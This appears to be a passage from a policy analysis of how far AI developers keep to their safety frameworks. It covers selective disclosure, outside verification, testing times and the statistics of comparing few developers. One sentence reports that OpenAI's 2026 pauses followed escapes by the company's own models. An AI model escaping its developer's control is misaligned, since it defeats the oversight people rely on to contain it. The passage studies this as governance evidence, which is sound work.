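The evidence on selective disclosure is mixed. AI companies disclosed much more about what their models could do than about security, but Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed to finish some tests on time. Kim and Lyon could detect selective reporting by electric utilities because they had data on the utilities' actual emissions. Nobody outside the AI companies has such a complete record of the companies' tests, though mandatory incident reports could provide part of it.

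So far there is little evidence on whether outside verification improves compliance with the frameworks. Responsible Care suggests, more specifically, that verification works when it checks a model's behavior but not when it checks a company's procedures. Anthropic's regular outside reviews cover procedures, so on this view they should have little effect by themselves. If developers begin outside testing at different times, researchers can compare those that have started with those that haven't.

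OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are consistent with the prediction about harm that developers would bear themselves, because the pauses followed escapes by the company's own models. The very low scores for protecting model weights seem to contradict the prediction, since a theft would hurt the developer first. However, those scores measure only what companies disclosed.

Thomas reports that OpenAI responded to competition by cutting the time it spent on safety tests before release. The pauses are evidence of the opposite. A few cases can't settle the question, but a record of testing times for every major release could, if developers published one or a regulator required it.

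The average effect will be the hardest to estimate. Developers adopted their frameworks between 2023 and 2025, so researchers could compare early adopters with companies that had not yet adopted one, as they did with members and non-members of environmental programs, but the small number of companies limits what they can learn. Six developers can be divided into three early and three late adopters in 20 ways, so all three early adopters would improve more than all three late ones 1 time in 20 by chance alone. Studying each model release separately would provide more data, but releases by the same company share the same managers and framework, so ten releases from one developer are much less informative than one release from each of ten developers.
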